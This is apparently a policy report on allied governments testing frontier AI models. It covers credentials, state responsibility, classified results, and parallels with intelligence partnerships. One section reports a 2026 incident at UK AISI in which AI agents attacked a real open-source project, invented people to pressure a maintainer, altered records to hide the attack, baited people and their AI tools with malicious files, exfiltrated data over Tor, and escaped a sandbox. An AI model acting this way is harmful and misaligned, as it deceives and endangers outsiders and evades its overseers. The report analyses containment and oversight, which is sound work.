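Credentials are probably the weakest point in the hypothetical test. They would open a version of the model with its safeguards off, so a thief would get a hacking tool that ordinary customers can't buy. Adding a second government also makes it more likely that access will outlast the test, because the developer, the Commission and UK AISI could each assume that one of the others had closed the accounts. Setting the accounts to expire automatically would prevent this with almost no effort.

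All seven categories concern harm that begins with a person or a leak, so none covers the accident at UK AISI two months later, which began with the models.

### What happened at UK AISI

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI was using seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. As usual, it had switched off the cyber filters and given the agents internet access, this time so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

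In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent publicly offered help to other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

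The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented harm.

The institute's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the sandbox. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or attack outside systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

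The institute's researchers later recreated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Better instructions would therefore help, but testers cannot count on a model to stay within the limits of the test.

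UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes as tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October. Later that month, it wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI, 2026).

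Testers still need to contain the models they test. In September, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian guidance published in November, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends credentials that testers can quickly revoke and emergency shutdowns they have already tested. An access holder could ask to see evidence of both before letting an ally start testing.

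### Which state answers for the harm

Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models in the July incident, so no second government was involved. If the Commission had supplied the model instead, and the maintainer had approved code that disabled computers in an American hospital, the general rules of international law on responsibility would have applied, because there is no special rule for AI tests.

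A state is responsible for the conduct of its public bodies when that conduct breaches an obligation to another state. UK AISI is a public body, and its staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters. Britain would struggle to argue that the agent's choice of target relieved it of responsibility. It could argue more convincingly that it had not broken any obligation. Governments disagree about whether a cyber intrusion by itself violates another country's sovereignty, and Britain has long held that it does not.

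The EU's responsibility would depend mainly on who controlled the testers. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011, an international organisation is responsible for the conduct of officials lent by a state if the organisation has effective control over that conduct. The EU would probably be responsible if British secondees ran the test in Brussels under the European Commission's direction, while Britain probably would be if UK AISI ran it on its own systems in London. Supplying the model would not normally make the EU responsible unless it knew the circumstances that made the test unlawful.

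None of this guarantees the hospital any money. It could sue the British government in Britain, but an American court might well find Britain immune. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim against Ethiopia over spyware on a man's computer in Maryland, because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. A hospital attacked by an agent running in London could have its claim dismissed for the same reason.

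The Commission and Britain would do better to agree before the test on who compensates the victims of an accident. Britain, as the testing government, should compensate them first, because it controls the internet connection and the monitoring and so can do most to prevent an accident. It could then recover part of the cost from the Commission if the Commission had insisted on a dangerous setting, or from the developer if the developer had concealed a known fault. A victim, such as a hospital, would not have to work out which of the three was to blame.

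In return for supplying the model, the Commission should have the right to inspect the test environment and to stop a run. The developer can already stop a run by revoking the credentials. But agents at UK AISI began acting against outsiders up to three days before anyone noticed, so the right to stop a run would be of little use unless the Commission could also see the monitoring live.

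## Who may see the results: commercial secrets, classified information and originator control

A government can obtain a model, ask an ally to test it, and then find that it is not allowed to read the full report. The developer wants to keep its trade secrets from competitors, and the testing government may have built the test from classified information, some of which may belong to a third country. Governments can usually work around these restrictions when they only want to understand a risk. The restrictions are much harder to work around when a regulator wants to act on the results, because it has to show its evidence to the company it accuses.

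### What a test produces

Suppose again that the Commission obtains an American model under the AI Act and UK AISI tests it in London. Different parties will want different parts of the results.

| Result | Strongest claim | Who else wants it | Reason to hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | The access holder, which asked for the test | The developer, the home government, other allies | Before launch, they tell competitors what the model can do |
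| Transcripts | The access holder, to check the scores | The developer, to learn why the model misbehaved | They can reveal the test questions and the developer's secrets |
| Methods | The testing government, which built them | Allies that want to run their own tests | A developer could train on them, and an attacker could copy them |
| Weak points in the model's safeguards | The developer, which can fix them | The access holder and the home government | Attackers could use them until the fix is ready |
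| Flaws the model finds in other software | Whoever maintains the software | Every government whose systems run it | The same |
| Judgements of risk | The access holder, which has to act on them | Other allies whose citizens use the model | They may draw on secret knowledge of weapons or intrusions |

The developer's claim to see the results is strongest before a launch. Outside evaluators shared their results with Anthropic before it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that their input contributes to the company's launch decisions. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. In its own pre-deployment tests, UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and these findings would have done little good if the developers had not heard about them.

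During an investigation, the Commission has a reason to delay sharing test results with the developer, who could otherwise change the model and then dispute the testers' findings. The Commission should still tell the developer about a dangerous vulnerability immediately, because leaving it unfixed to strengthen the case would put the public at risk.

The home government's claim to see the results is harder to limit. According to NIST, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose national security experts from across the US government regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations. An ally that sends a result to CAISI should therefore ask which other agencies will see it.

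### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes how the British and American institutes should decide what to share with the international network. For each kind of information, it asks whether the information could include a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or harm national security. Under the proposal, the institutes should share the information if both answers are clearly no, and should not share it with the network for now if either answer is yes. They would decide unclear cases one by one.

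| Tier | Examples | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | The whole network |
| "Gray area" | Early research, capability forecasts, detailed test methods, results shared after a model's release | Depends on the case |
| "High trust" | Access to unreleased models, results shared before release, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Not the network, but possibly a trusted ally |

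The proposal puts both access to an unreleased model and the results of testing it in the most restricted tier. Thurnherr's two main reasons are that companies that lose trust in an institute may stop giving it models, and that a leak could help commercial competitors or rival states. Leaked results can also point a malicious group towards research it would not have thought of. The proposal leaves room for bilateral sharing even in this tier, so it doesn't rule out an arrangement between two allies.

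Events in 2026 give mixed support to the first reason. UK AISI lost early access to some models that September, but nobody has publicly accused it of sharing too much. The White House request explains at least part of the loss, and the July security incident may have contributed. The proposal assumes that the British and American institutes are a pair with common interests, but in September Washington treated Britain as one of the outsiders. Handling secrets carefully could not protect the institute from that, although carelessness would presumably have made things worse.

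The proposal also relies on the release date to separate the top two tiers, which works badly for restricted models such as Mythos Preview. That model never went on general sale, but UK AISI published its main findings on it in April. The institute had estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Publishing the findings evidently did not damage Anthropic's trust in the institute, since the company gave it early access to its next models in June. However, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview before the findings came out.

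Incident reports also turned out to be easier to share than their place in the top tier suggests. UK AISI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of the July incident. eWeek reports that Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with the earlier Mythos model. In October AISI described its security changes, hoping to help others who do similar work. AISI could do all this without publishing a map of its network. Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports and recommends splitting all the categories more finely, and the 2026 incidents are a good reason to do so.

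Thurnherr expected companies' trust in institutes to matter less if the institutes gained the power to compel access. Only the EU has that power, so UK AISI would depend more on the developer's trust than the Commission would, and would have more reason to protect the developer's secrets in a joint test.

### Originator control

Originator control is the rule that whoever supplies information decides whether the recipient may pass it on. Suppose an American intelligence agency tells Britain how a hostile state breaks into the equipment that runs power grids. With the agency's permission, UK AISI builds a test around the technique, and the model completes the attack. The Commission reads the report and wants to warn the French and German governments. It must first ask Britain, which must ask the agency. If the agency refuses, Britain may be unable to tell the Commission why, or even that an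 American source exists.

UK AISI itself discovered the most important fact in the report, which is that the model could carry out the attack. But it can't describe the result in any detail without revealing the technique, so the American agency ends up controlling a British finding about a model that the Commission obtained.

The rule also limits how the recipient uses the information. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021), which covers classified information, bars each side from using the other's material for a new purpose without written consent. If Britain supplied its report to help the Commission understand a risk, the Commission could not use it as evidence for a fine without that consent.

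The Commission might try to avoid this with a contract that gives it ownership of UK AISI's report. That would help with the parts UK AISI wrote from scratch, but the American agency would keep its rights over the technique. Members of intelligence partnerships accept such limits because they would all share much less without them.

### Why the access holder may lack clearance

To test whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, testers must be able to recognise correct answers, which are secret. Biological and cyber tests need less classified knowledge because much of the research is public, though the best ones may still draw on intelligence. Officials classify tests that use secret information, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read the full results.

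Anthropic already works under such limits, since it cannot read the full report of the nuclear-risk tests on its own models. It leaves those tests to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, and that Anthropic does not publish the results.

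The Commission could end up in the same position. Many AI Office engineers have probably never needed a clearance, and each would have to get one from their own country's security authority. Britain could also decide that only a few of them needed to see the results. The AI Office's head might have to decide whether to restrict a model based on a one-page summary of a test that none of the office's technical staff had examined.

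Classified testing can also depend on politics. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to use weapons without human involvement. On President Trump's instructions, the Department of Energy, NNSA's parent, then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. If the review had ended the nuclear tests, Anthropic could not simply have hired another evaluator, because no private evaluator has the same knowledge.

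### Nuclear secrets and the 1958 agreement

In the United States, information usually becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear weapons information is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person has never seen a secret document. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that this "born secret" doctrine may well cover the output of an AI model.

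Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is from 1979, when the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication with a preliminary injunction, accepting that the danger lay in how Morland had combined the material. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeal court ruled on the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would find a developer liable if its model combined material in the same way. That seems a little too confident, since the Atomic Energy Act's criminal penalties require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data would be used to do so.

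A developer's lawyers would worry about letting testers in London question its model about nuclear weapons. If the model answered well enough, the transcript could be Restricted Data, and the developer would have sent it abroad from its own servers. The developer would have good reason to insist that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) run the test instead.

Britain is better placed than most allies to learn about the results because of the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement, which governs how the two countries exchange nuclear information and material. They signed it on 3 July 1958, and it took effect a month later, according to UK Parliament's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958). The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the agreement has significantly reduced the cost of Britain's nuclear deterrent. In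 2024 the two countries removed the expiry date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

The agreement is about weapons and naval reactors. For some sensitive information, the text published by the UK Government (2024) lets the originating country decide whether sharing is necessary to improve the other's ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons, and testing a chatbot doesn't improve that ability. Older provisions on assessing an enemy's nuclear capabilities might fit better, but neither government has said that it uses the agreement for AI tests.

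The Commission has no equivalent agreement, and Britain could not pass it American weapons data without American permission. The Commission can realistically expect no more than a short summary from its allies on nuclear risks. It could also turn to France, a nuclear power inside the EU, but French officials would want to control their own secrets too.

### What the EU's agreements allow

The EU's 2021 agreement with Britain does not oblige either side to provide classified information. The recipient needs the provider's written consent, normally for each release, before passing any on to a third party. But the two sides can agree on procedures for whole categories of information, and AI test results would be a sensible category to add. Sharing information with contractors also requires consent, as well as clearances for their staff and premises, which could matter if the Commission wanted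 a private expert to check UK AISI's work.

Each British classification level has an EU counterpart, but the EU's "confidential" level has no British one, so Britain protects such material as secret. Staff normally need a clearance for EU material marked confidential or above and for British material marked secret or above. If UK AISI can write its report at the lowest level, "official-sensitive", far more AI Office staff will be able to read it. The department that owns a secret also has a say in who sees it. UK MOD's *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021) allows British defence secrets to go to EU institutions only for a business requirement that the defence ministry has endorsed.

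The agreement covers the Commission, the Council and a few other bodies, but not ENISA or the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission would therefore need British consent before sharing a classified report with either.

The European Union (2007) has a similar agreement with the United States. A clearance or a senior post does not entitle anyone to see American material, and the EU may not declassify it without written consent, even if the document appears to allow it. The two sides can settle disputes only by talking to each other. Either can leave with 90 days' notice but must keep protecting the material it has already received.

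Both agreements are general frameworks that governments can supplement for a particular project. The EU and the United States did this to protect sensitive information during the launch of Galileo navigation satellites, in an agreement published by the Council of the European Union. A similar supplement for AI tests could specify who may read a report and what they may use it for.

### When the Commission needs evidence

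If the European Commission decides from the British report that the developer has broken the AI Act and wants to fine it, the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives the developer access to the evidence once it has received the preliminary findings. Under Article 8, the developer gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get the whole file unredacted. They may not show it to the developer, and they may use it only for the case and related proceedings. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document from them too, if the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh the developer's right to be heard.

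Britain might hope to keep its report out of the file. Article 8(5) excludes confidential information and internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel, national authorities and "other competent authorities". UK AISI could argue that it is one of these other authorities, but it is not a regulator, and a court might decide that the phrase covers only European bodies. The Commission could call the report an internal document on the grounds that an expert wrote it on the Commission's behalf. However, the Commission's guidance for competition cases gives companies access to the results of studies it has commissioned. Article 8(5) also lets the Commission disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

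Article 9 conflicts with originator control because anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for open proceedings is taken to agree that the developer's side may have access to them under Article 8. Under originator control, the Commission would need express consent. If the Commission sees an overriding interest in disclosing confidential information, it gives the supplier one week to object. It can then overrule the objection and disclose the information after at least another week. Britain would struggle to consult an American intelligence agency in that time.

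If the report is classified, Britain should win this argument. The EU's international agreements bind its institutions and take precedence over a Commission regulation, so the Commission could not rely on presumed consent to release a British secret. The agreement does not protect information that is sensitive but unclassified, such as UK AISI's ordinary test methods. British officials would therefore be tempted to classify more of the report than they need to, and fewer people in Brussels could then read it.

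The Commission could lose its case if it respects a British refusal to let it disclose evidence. In its 2013 *Kadi* judgment, about a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen, the Court of Justice held that if an authority withholds evidence from the EU courts, they must decide on the material it has disclosed. If a court requests classified information, the agreement with Britain requires the recipient to tell the other side, take its views into account as far as possible, and protect the material if the law compels disclosure. This is hard to reconcile with the need for written consent before sharing information with an unlisted EU institution. Britain would want the question settled before it sent anything to Brussels.

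### Summaries, cleared lawyers and open tests

The easiest solution is an unclassified summary. UK AISI could tell the Commission that the model completed an attack on power-grid equipment and how often it succeeded, without describing the technique. This would justify a closer look at the model, and Britain could probably allow the Commission to warn other allies. The summary would be poor evidence for a fine, because models have cheated in UK AISI's cyber evaluations before and the developer could fairly object that it had no way to check whether this one had.

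A second possibility is to show the full report to lawyers and technical experts with security clearances. Article 8 already provides for outside advisers who see more than their client does, but they would also need clearances and British consent. Anthropic's provider in the EU is an Irish subsidiary, so its Irish lawyers would normally apply to the Irish authorities for clearance. An American lawyer's US clearance would not by itself satisfy Britain. Vetting can take months. British courts use cleared lawyers called special advocates in some security cases. These lawyers have long complained that they can barely communicate with the person they represent once they have seen the secret evidence. Similarly, a cleared expert might notice a badly designed test but could not ask the developer's engineers why the model behaved as it did.

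Repeating the test with open material would usually be best for enforcement. NNSA and Anthropic did something close to this when they built a classifier, an AI system that detects dangerous nuclear conversations. They could not exchange NNSA's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's users. According to Anthropic, NNSA instead wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level the company could receive. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms.

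In the power-grid case, testers could build a second task around a publicly documented technique of similar difficulty. If the model succeeded, the Commission could show the developer every step, and the developer could run the task itself. The Commission's staff could also run it, which would answer any complaint that the case depended on a foreign government.

An open test can still miss what the secret one found. Anthropic's classifier made no false alarms on artificial prompts, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A model might likewise fail at the public version of an attack but succeed at the secret one. The Commission would then know about a danger it could not prove. It could ask the developer to fix the problem voluntarily, or ask Britain to declassify just enough to support an order. British experts would also have to review the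 open test first, to make sure it doesn't resemble the secret one so closely that it reveals the technique.

Much of this is easier if the two sides plan for it before the test. UK AISI could write the main report without secrets and put the technique in a classified annex. Britain could agree in advance that the Commission may use the annex as a lead for designing open tests, because even that use needs consent. The two sides should also set a deadline for answering requests to release more, because a dangerous model could otherwise stay on sale while officials in London wait for a reply from Washington.

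## What intelligence partnerships show: one state's cables or territory, another's equipment

For decades, intelligence partnerships have paired a state that has an important cable or a useful piece of land with an ally that has the equipment to intercept and search communications. In three well-known cases, Germany, Denmark and Australia provided the access and the United States provided most of the equipment. The host countries correspond to the access holder in model testing, and the United States to the testing government.

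All three hosts gained intelligence and skills that they would have struggled to get alone. But Germany didn't properly check what its partner was searching for, and its equipment was used to search for the communications of neighbouring governments. The Danish press has reported much the same about Denmark. Australia can see more of what its partner does because it has put its own staff inside the American-equipped station, though critics doubt how much control this gives it.

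### Operation Eikonal and the German search terms

In 2004 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, began tapping cables at a Deutsche Telekom switching centre in Frankfurt with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for intercepting communications. *Unnoticed leak answers and raises questions about operation Eikonal* (2015) describes the operation as part of RAMPART-A, an NSA umbrella programme. The two services wanted intelligence on Russia, the Middle East and North Africa, but some of the cables came from friendly countries such as Austria.

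Deutsche Telekom opened its international transit cables to the BND under a contract. The NSA supplied technology and expertise, and in return the BND searched the traffic for the NSA's targets and passed on the results. The BND could not lawfully hand over Germans' communications, so it had to filter them out first. Its filter caught about 95% of them in tests and at least 99% in live use, with a manual check when necessary, but missing even 1% could let through many messages on a major cable.

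The BND also stretched its legal powers. It obtained an order under the law on intercepting Germans' communications, which reassured Deutsche Telekom, and then used the connection mainly to collect foreign traffic. If the Commission demanded access to a model under the AI Act for one stated purpose and let an ally run tests for another, the developer could accuse it of something similar.

Eikonal ended in 2008. BND witnesses later told a parliamentary inquiry that the filtering had never become reliable enough and that the intelligence left after filtering had disappointed the Americans. The BND had evidently learned a good deal, because it soon tried to tap cables without the NSA. *How the German Foreign Intelligence Agency BND tapped the Internet Exchange Point* reports that the BND held a planning meeting in August 2008 with DE-CIX, the big internet exchange in Frankfurt.

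The fullest evidence about what the NSA searched for comes from Bad Aibling, a satellite interception station in Bavaria. The Americans handed it over to the BND in 2004, and the BND shared what it collected there. A 2002 agreement prohibited targeting Germans and allowed European targets only for a few specific topics. By 2013 the NSA had supplied about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet identifiers as search terms, known as selectors, according to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015). There were fewer internet targets than identifiers, since one email address could produce up to 20 selectors in different encodings.

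The BND's automatic filter checked for obvious signs of a German target, such as a .de address or the German dialling code. It caught a German's Hotmail address only if somebody at the BND had already noticed it, and it barely checked for other Europeans. The NSA attached notes to its internet selectors explaining why it wanted each one, but for technical reasons the BND could not see the notes.

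In August 2013, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance that summer, two BND employees went through the selectors. One found almost 2,000 politically sensitive email selectors, and the other found more than 10,000 that belonged to government agencies in 18 EU countries. The BND could therefore have found much of the problem years earlier by checking the selectors.

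The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up its inquiry in March 2014. The government refused to show members the lists and appointed Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, to read them instead. In an interview in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, Will reminded Graulich that the government had chosen and paid him against the opposition's wishes. His findings were still uncomfortable for the government. On the main list of rejected selectors, 62% of the underlying phone numbers and addresses belonged to government agencies of EU member states. The BND did not block most of the European government addresses until after August 2013, and 87% had been active for more than 100 days. About 250 German selectors had also been active at some point. Graulich considered the broad targeting of European governments a severe breach of the 2002 agreement.

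The NSA may have obtained few messages this way. Bad Aibling intercepted satellite links from crisis regions such as Afghanistan, so it would have picked up a French official's email only if it travelled over one of those links. Germany was also in a poor position to complain. Der Spiegel's *German Intelligence Also Snooped on White House* reports that the BND had aimed just under 4,000 selectors at American targets between 1998 and 2006.

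### What the German courts decided

Opposition parties sued in the Federal Constitutional Court to get the lists, and lost. The court's *Order of 13 October 2016* held that Graulich's report did not satisfy parliament's right to evidence, but that the government's interest in secrecy outweighed that right. Germany had promised the United States confidentiality and could reasonably fear that other services would stop cooperating. Originator control, the supplier's right to decide who else sees its information, therefore prevailed over a parliament investigating its own intelligence service. If British testers used secret questions on a model that the Commission had obtained, members of the European Parliament who asked to see the questions might be refused for similar reasons.

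In 2020 the court was much stricter about the cooperation itself. Journalists and civil rights groups had challenged the law on foreign surveillance, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) held that fundamental rights bind the German state abroad and protect foreigners there against telecommunications surveillance. Graulich had assumed the opposite in 2015. The ruling also covered cooperation with foreign services and the transfer of data to them, as Etteldorf explains in *Federal Constitutional Court upholds journalists’ complaint* (2020). The court gave parliament until the end of 2021 to rewrite the law, according to PBS's *German court nixes law allowing foreign telecom monitoring*.

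The judges allowed cooperation to continue on condition that the BND kept essential responsibility for the data it collected and analysed. Running a partner's selectors without examining them would not meet that standard. The new law took effect in 2022, 18 years after Eikonal began, and created an independent control council to review the BND's surveillance. It took a foreign leak and a lawsuit to bring about these changes.

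### Denmark's cables

Denmark's military intelligence service, FE, has tapped international cables with the NSA's help since the 1990s. *Danish military intelligence uses XKEYSCORE to tap cables* (2020) reports that the NSA got access to traffic on Danish soil and in return gave FE an advanced American system for collecting and searching it, including XKEYSCORE, the NSA's own search software. It also reports that FE showed the cable company the only copy of their agreement, then locked it in a safe at FE headquarters.

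Some of this became public in 2014 through Snowden's documents. The Local's *Danes tapped Norway data for NSA* (2014) quotes an instruction in the NSA director's briefing notes to remind the Danes of the long partnership. In August 2020, it emerged that a whistleblower inside FE had accused the service of acting unlawfully and misleading its oversight board. DatacenterDynamics reports the further claim that the NSA had used the data for American interests, sometimes at Denmark's expense.

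In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and other European media reported that the NSA had used the Danish cables to spy on European politicians. The Record's *NSA spied on European politicians through Danish telecommunications hub* dates the spying to between 2012 and 2014. DR's sources had seen an internal investigation that FE carried out after the Snowden leaks. So FE, like the BND, seems to have checked the NSA's searches only after someone else had exposed the NSA.

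Denmark's neighbours demanded an explanation. Defence minister Trine Bramsen answered that "systematic interception of close allies is unacceptable", according to CPH Post's *Denmark allows NSA espionage via Danish cables* (2021). The justice ministry left it unclear whether Denmark would share the results of its official inquiry with other governments.

That inquiry, by a commission of judges, cleared FE in December 2021, but most of its report is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the commission rejected the facts DR reported or only the conclusion that FE had broken the law. Prosecutors then charged FE's former head and a former defence minister with disclosing state secrets. They dropped both cases in November 2023, after the Supreme Court ruled against holding the trials entirely behind closed doors. Neither Denmark nor the United States has announced an end to the cable partnership.

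### Pine Gap

Pine Gap is a ground station near Alice Springs, in central Australia, that controls American intelligence satellites and receives their signals. The United States and Australia signed its founding treaty in 1966 for an initial ten years and have extended it since. Australia supplied a remote site within view of satellites over Asia and too far inland for foreign ships to listen in easily. In return, it gets intelligence and warnings of missile launches. Australian ministers also argue that the station supports the American nuclear guarantee. In an analysis of a 2019 government statement, The Strategist's *The joint facilities* notes a newer justification, the security of Australia's maritime trade routes.

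When the arrangement started, there was a lot that Australia didn't know. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. Declassified Australia's *THE MYTH OF A ‘JOINT’ PINE GAP* (2026) recounts that American bases in Australia were likely to be involved and that nobody in Washington told the prime minister. Any American base included in the alert could also have been a Soviet target.

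Australia responded over the following years by asking for jobs inside the stations. In a statement from the late 1980s, kept by PM Transcripts, Bob Hawke's government announced that Australians would fill senior management positions at Pine Gap. At Nurrungar, a second American station, Australians already made up about 40% of the staff in key operational areas. The government argued that with this many Australians in operations and management, it could be sure it knew everything the stations did.

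Australian governments call the principle "full knowledge and concurrence". Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail what an American facility on its territory can do. Concurrence means that Australia has approved the facility's functions, but not necessarily each task, so the United States can use Pine Gap in an operation that Australia never specifically agreed to. The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013) disputes that the principle began only under Hawke, but everyone seems to agree that Australia's knowledge improved over time.

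People outside government have little means of checking how well this works. Pyne, then defence minister, acknowledged in his *Ministerial Statement* to parliament (2019) that relatively few people are briefed on the most sensitive work. He also emphasised that Australians held key decision-making positions and took part directly in tasking. Alice Springs News was sceptical of that claim, and Declassified Australia calls the government's claim to be in control "a fudge". Richard Marles, a later defence minister, conceded that the framework was "not set and forget" and had to keep up with technology, according to The Canberra Times' *Pine Gap protects our sovereignty, US deal stays*.

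An Australian working on the operations floor is still a much stronger check than a filter that looks for .de addresses, because a colleague can ask what a search is for. Pine Gap has also lasted more than half a century without the kind of crisis that Germany and Denmark had with their neighbours. Its targets probably explain some of that, since Australians have less reason to object to intercepting Chinese missile signals than Germans have to spying on French officials.

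### How UKUSA divides the work

The UKUSA agreement is broader than any of these deals because all its members provide both access and skill. Britain and the United States signed it on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime work on intercepting and decrypting communications. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*. The NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) still described the agreement as the foundation of cooperation among these five countries, known as the Five Eyes.

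The members divide the world roughly by region. New Zealand, for example, covers the South Pacific, and Australia covers much of Asia. Each can intercept signals that the others can't easily reach from their own territory. They exchange raw intercepts, methods and equipment as well as finished reports. The default is to share everything, and a party needs the other's agreement to make an exception. The 1946 text commits both sides to keep exceptions to an absolute minimum. The British and American AI institutes could not adopt the same default unless developers gave them the right to share access to any model.

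UKUSA has survived serious disputes. Washington forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt in 1956, and Henry Kissinger briefly cut part of the intelligence flow to London in 1973. Canada and New Zealand refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A member that left would lose its partners' coverage of most of the world and have to replace shared equipment and procedures. The agreement is also easy to adapt, because its working details are in appendices that the partners could revise without renegotiating the basic bargain. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* explains that they drafted and revised these appendices over the ten years after the agreement was signed.

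Secrecy also helped protect the partnership from political disputes. Both governments promised not to tell any third party about the agreement, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. Politicians could quarrel in public while the services kept working together, since few voters knew there was an agreement to end. A partnership between AI institutes would lack this protection, because officials announce such partnerships in press releases, and when a developer skips a test, newspapers report it within weeks.

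### Partial cuts and how they ended

The United States has several times cut off part of what it shares with a partner and later restored it.

| | New Zealand, from 1985 | Ukraine, March 2025 | Ukraine, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons | A public quarrel between the two presidents over peace talks | Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, according to Kyiv |
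| What stopped | Much of the intelligence that the United States produced, and joint military exercises | Intelligence that included data for long-range strikes | Warnings of ballistic missile launches, according to Kyiv |
| What continued | Membership of UKUSA, and intelligence from Britain and Australia | Intelligence from European partners | Everything, according to Washington |
| How long | More than two decades, with gradual improvement | About a week | Three days, according to Kyiv |
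| What ended it | Better relations, without a change in New Zealand's nuclear policy | Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal | No public explanation |

New Zealand could endure a long cut in American intelligence because its other partners kept sharing theirs. It continued to supply them, and in 1989 it opened a new satellite interception station at Waihopai. The Americans would have lost coverage of the South Pacific if they had expelled New Zealand from UKUSA altogether.

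Ukraine had fewer alternatives. President Volodymyr Zelensky told NBC that it cooperates with dozens of countries on intelligence but gets data on Russian ballistic missile launches only from the United States, according to h.ua's *Зеленський заявив, що США відновили обмін розвідданими з Україною* (2026). The missiles are fast, so a warning that comes a few minutes late is nearly useless. In March 2025, even a short interruption put heavy pressure on Kyiv during negotiations.

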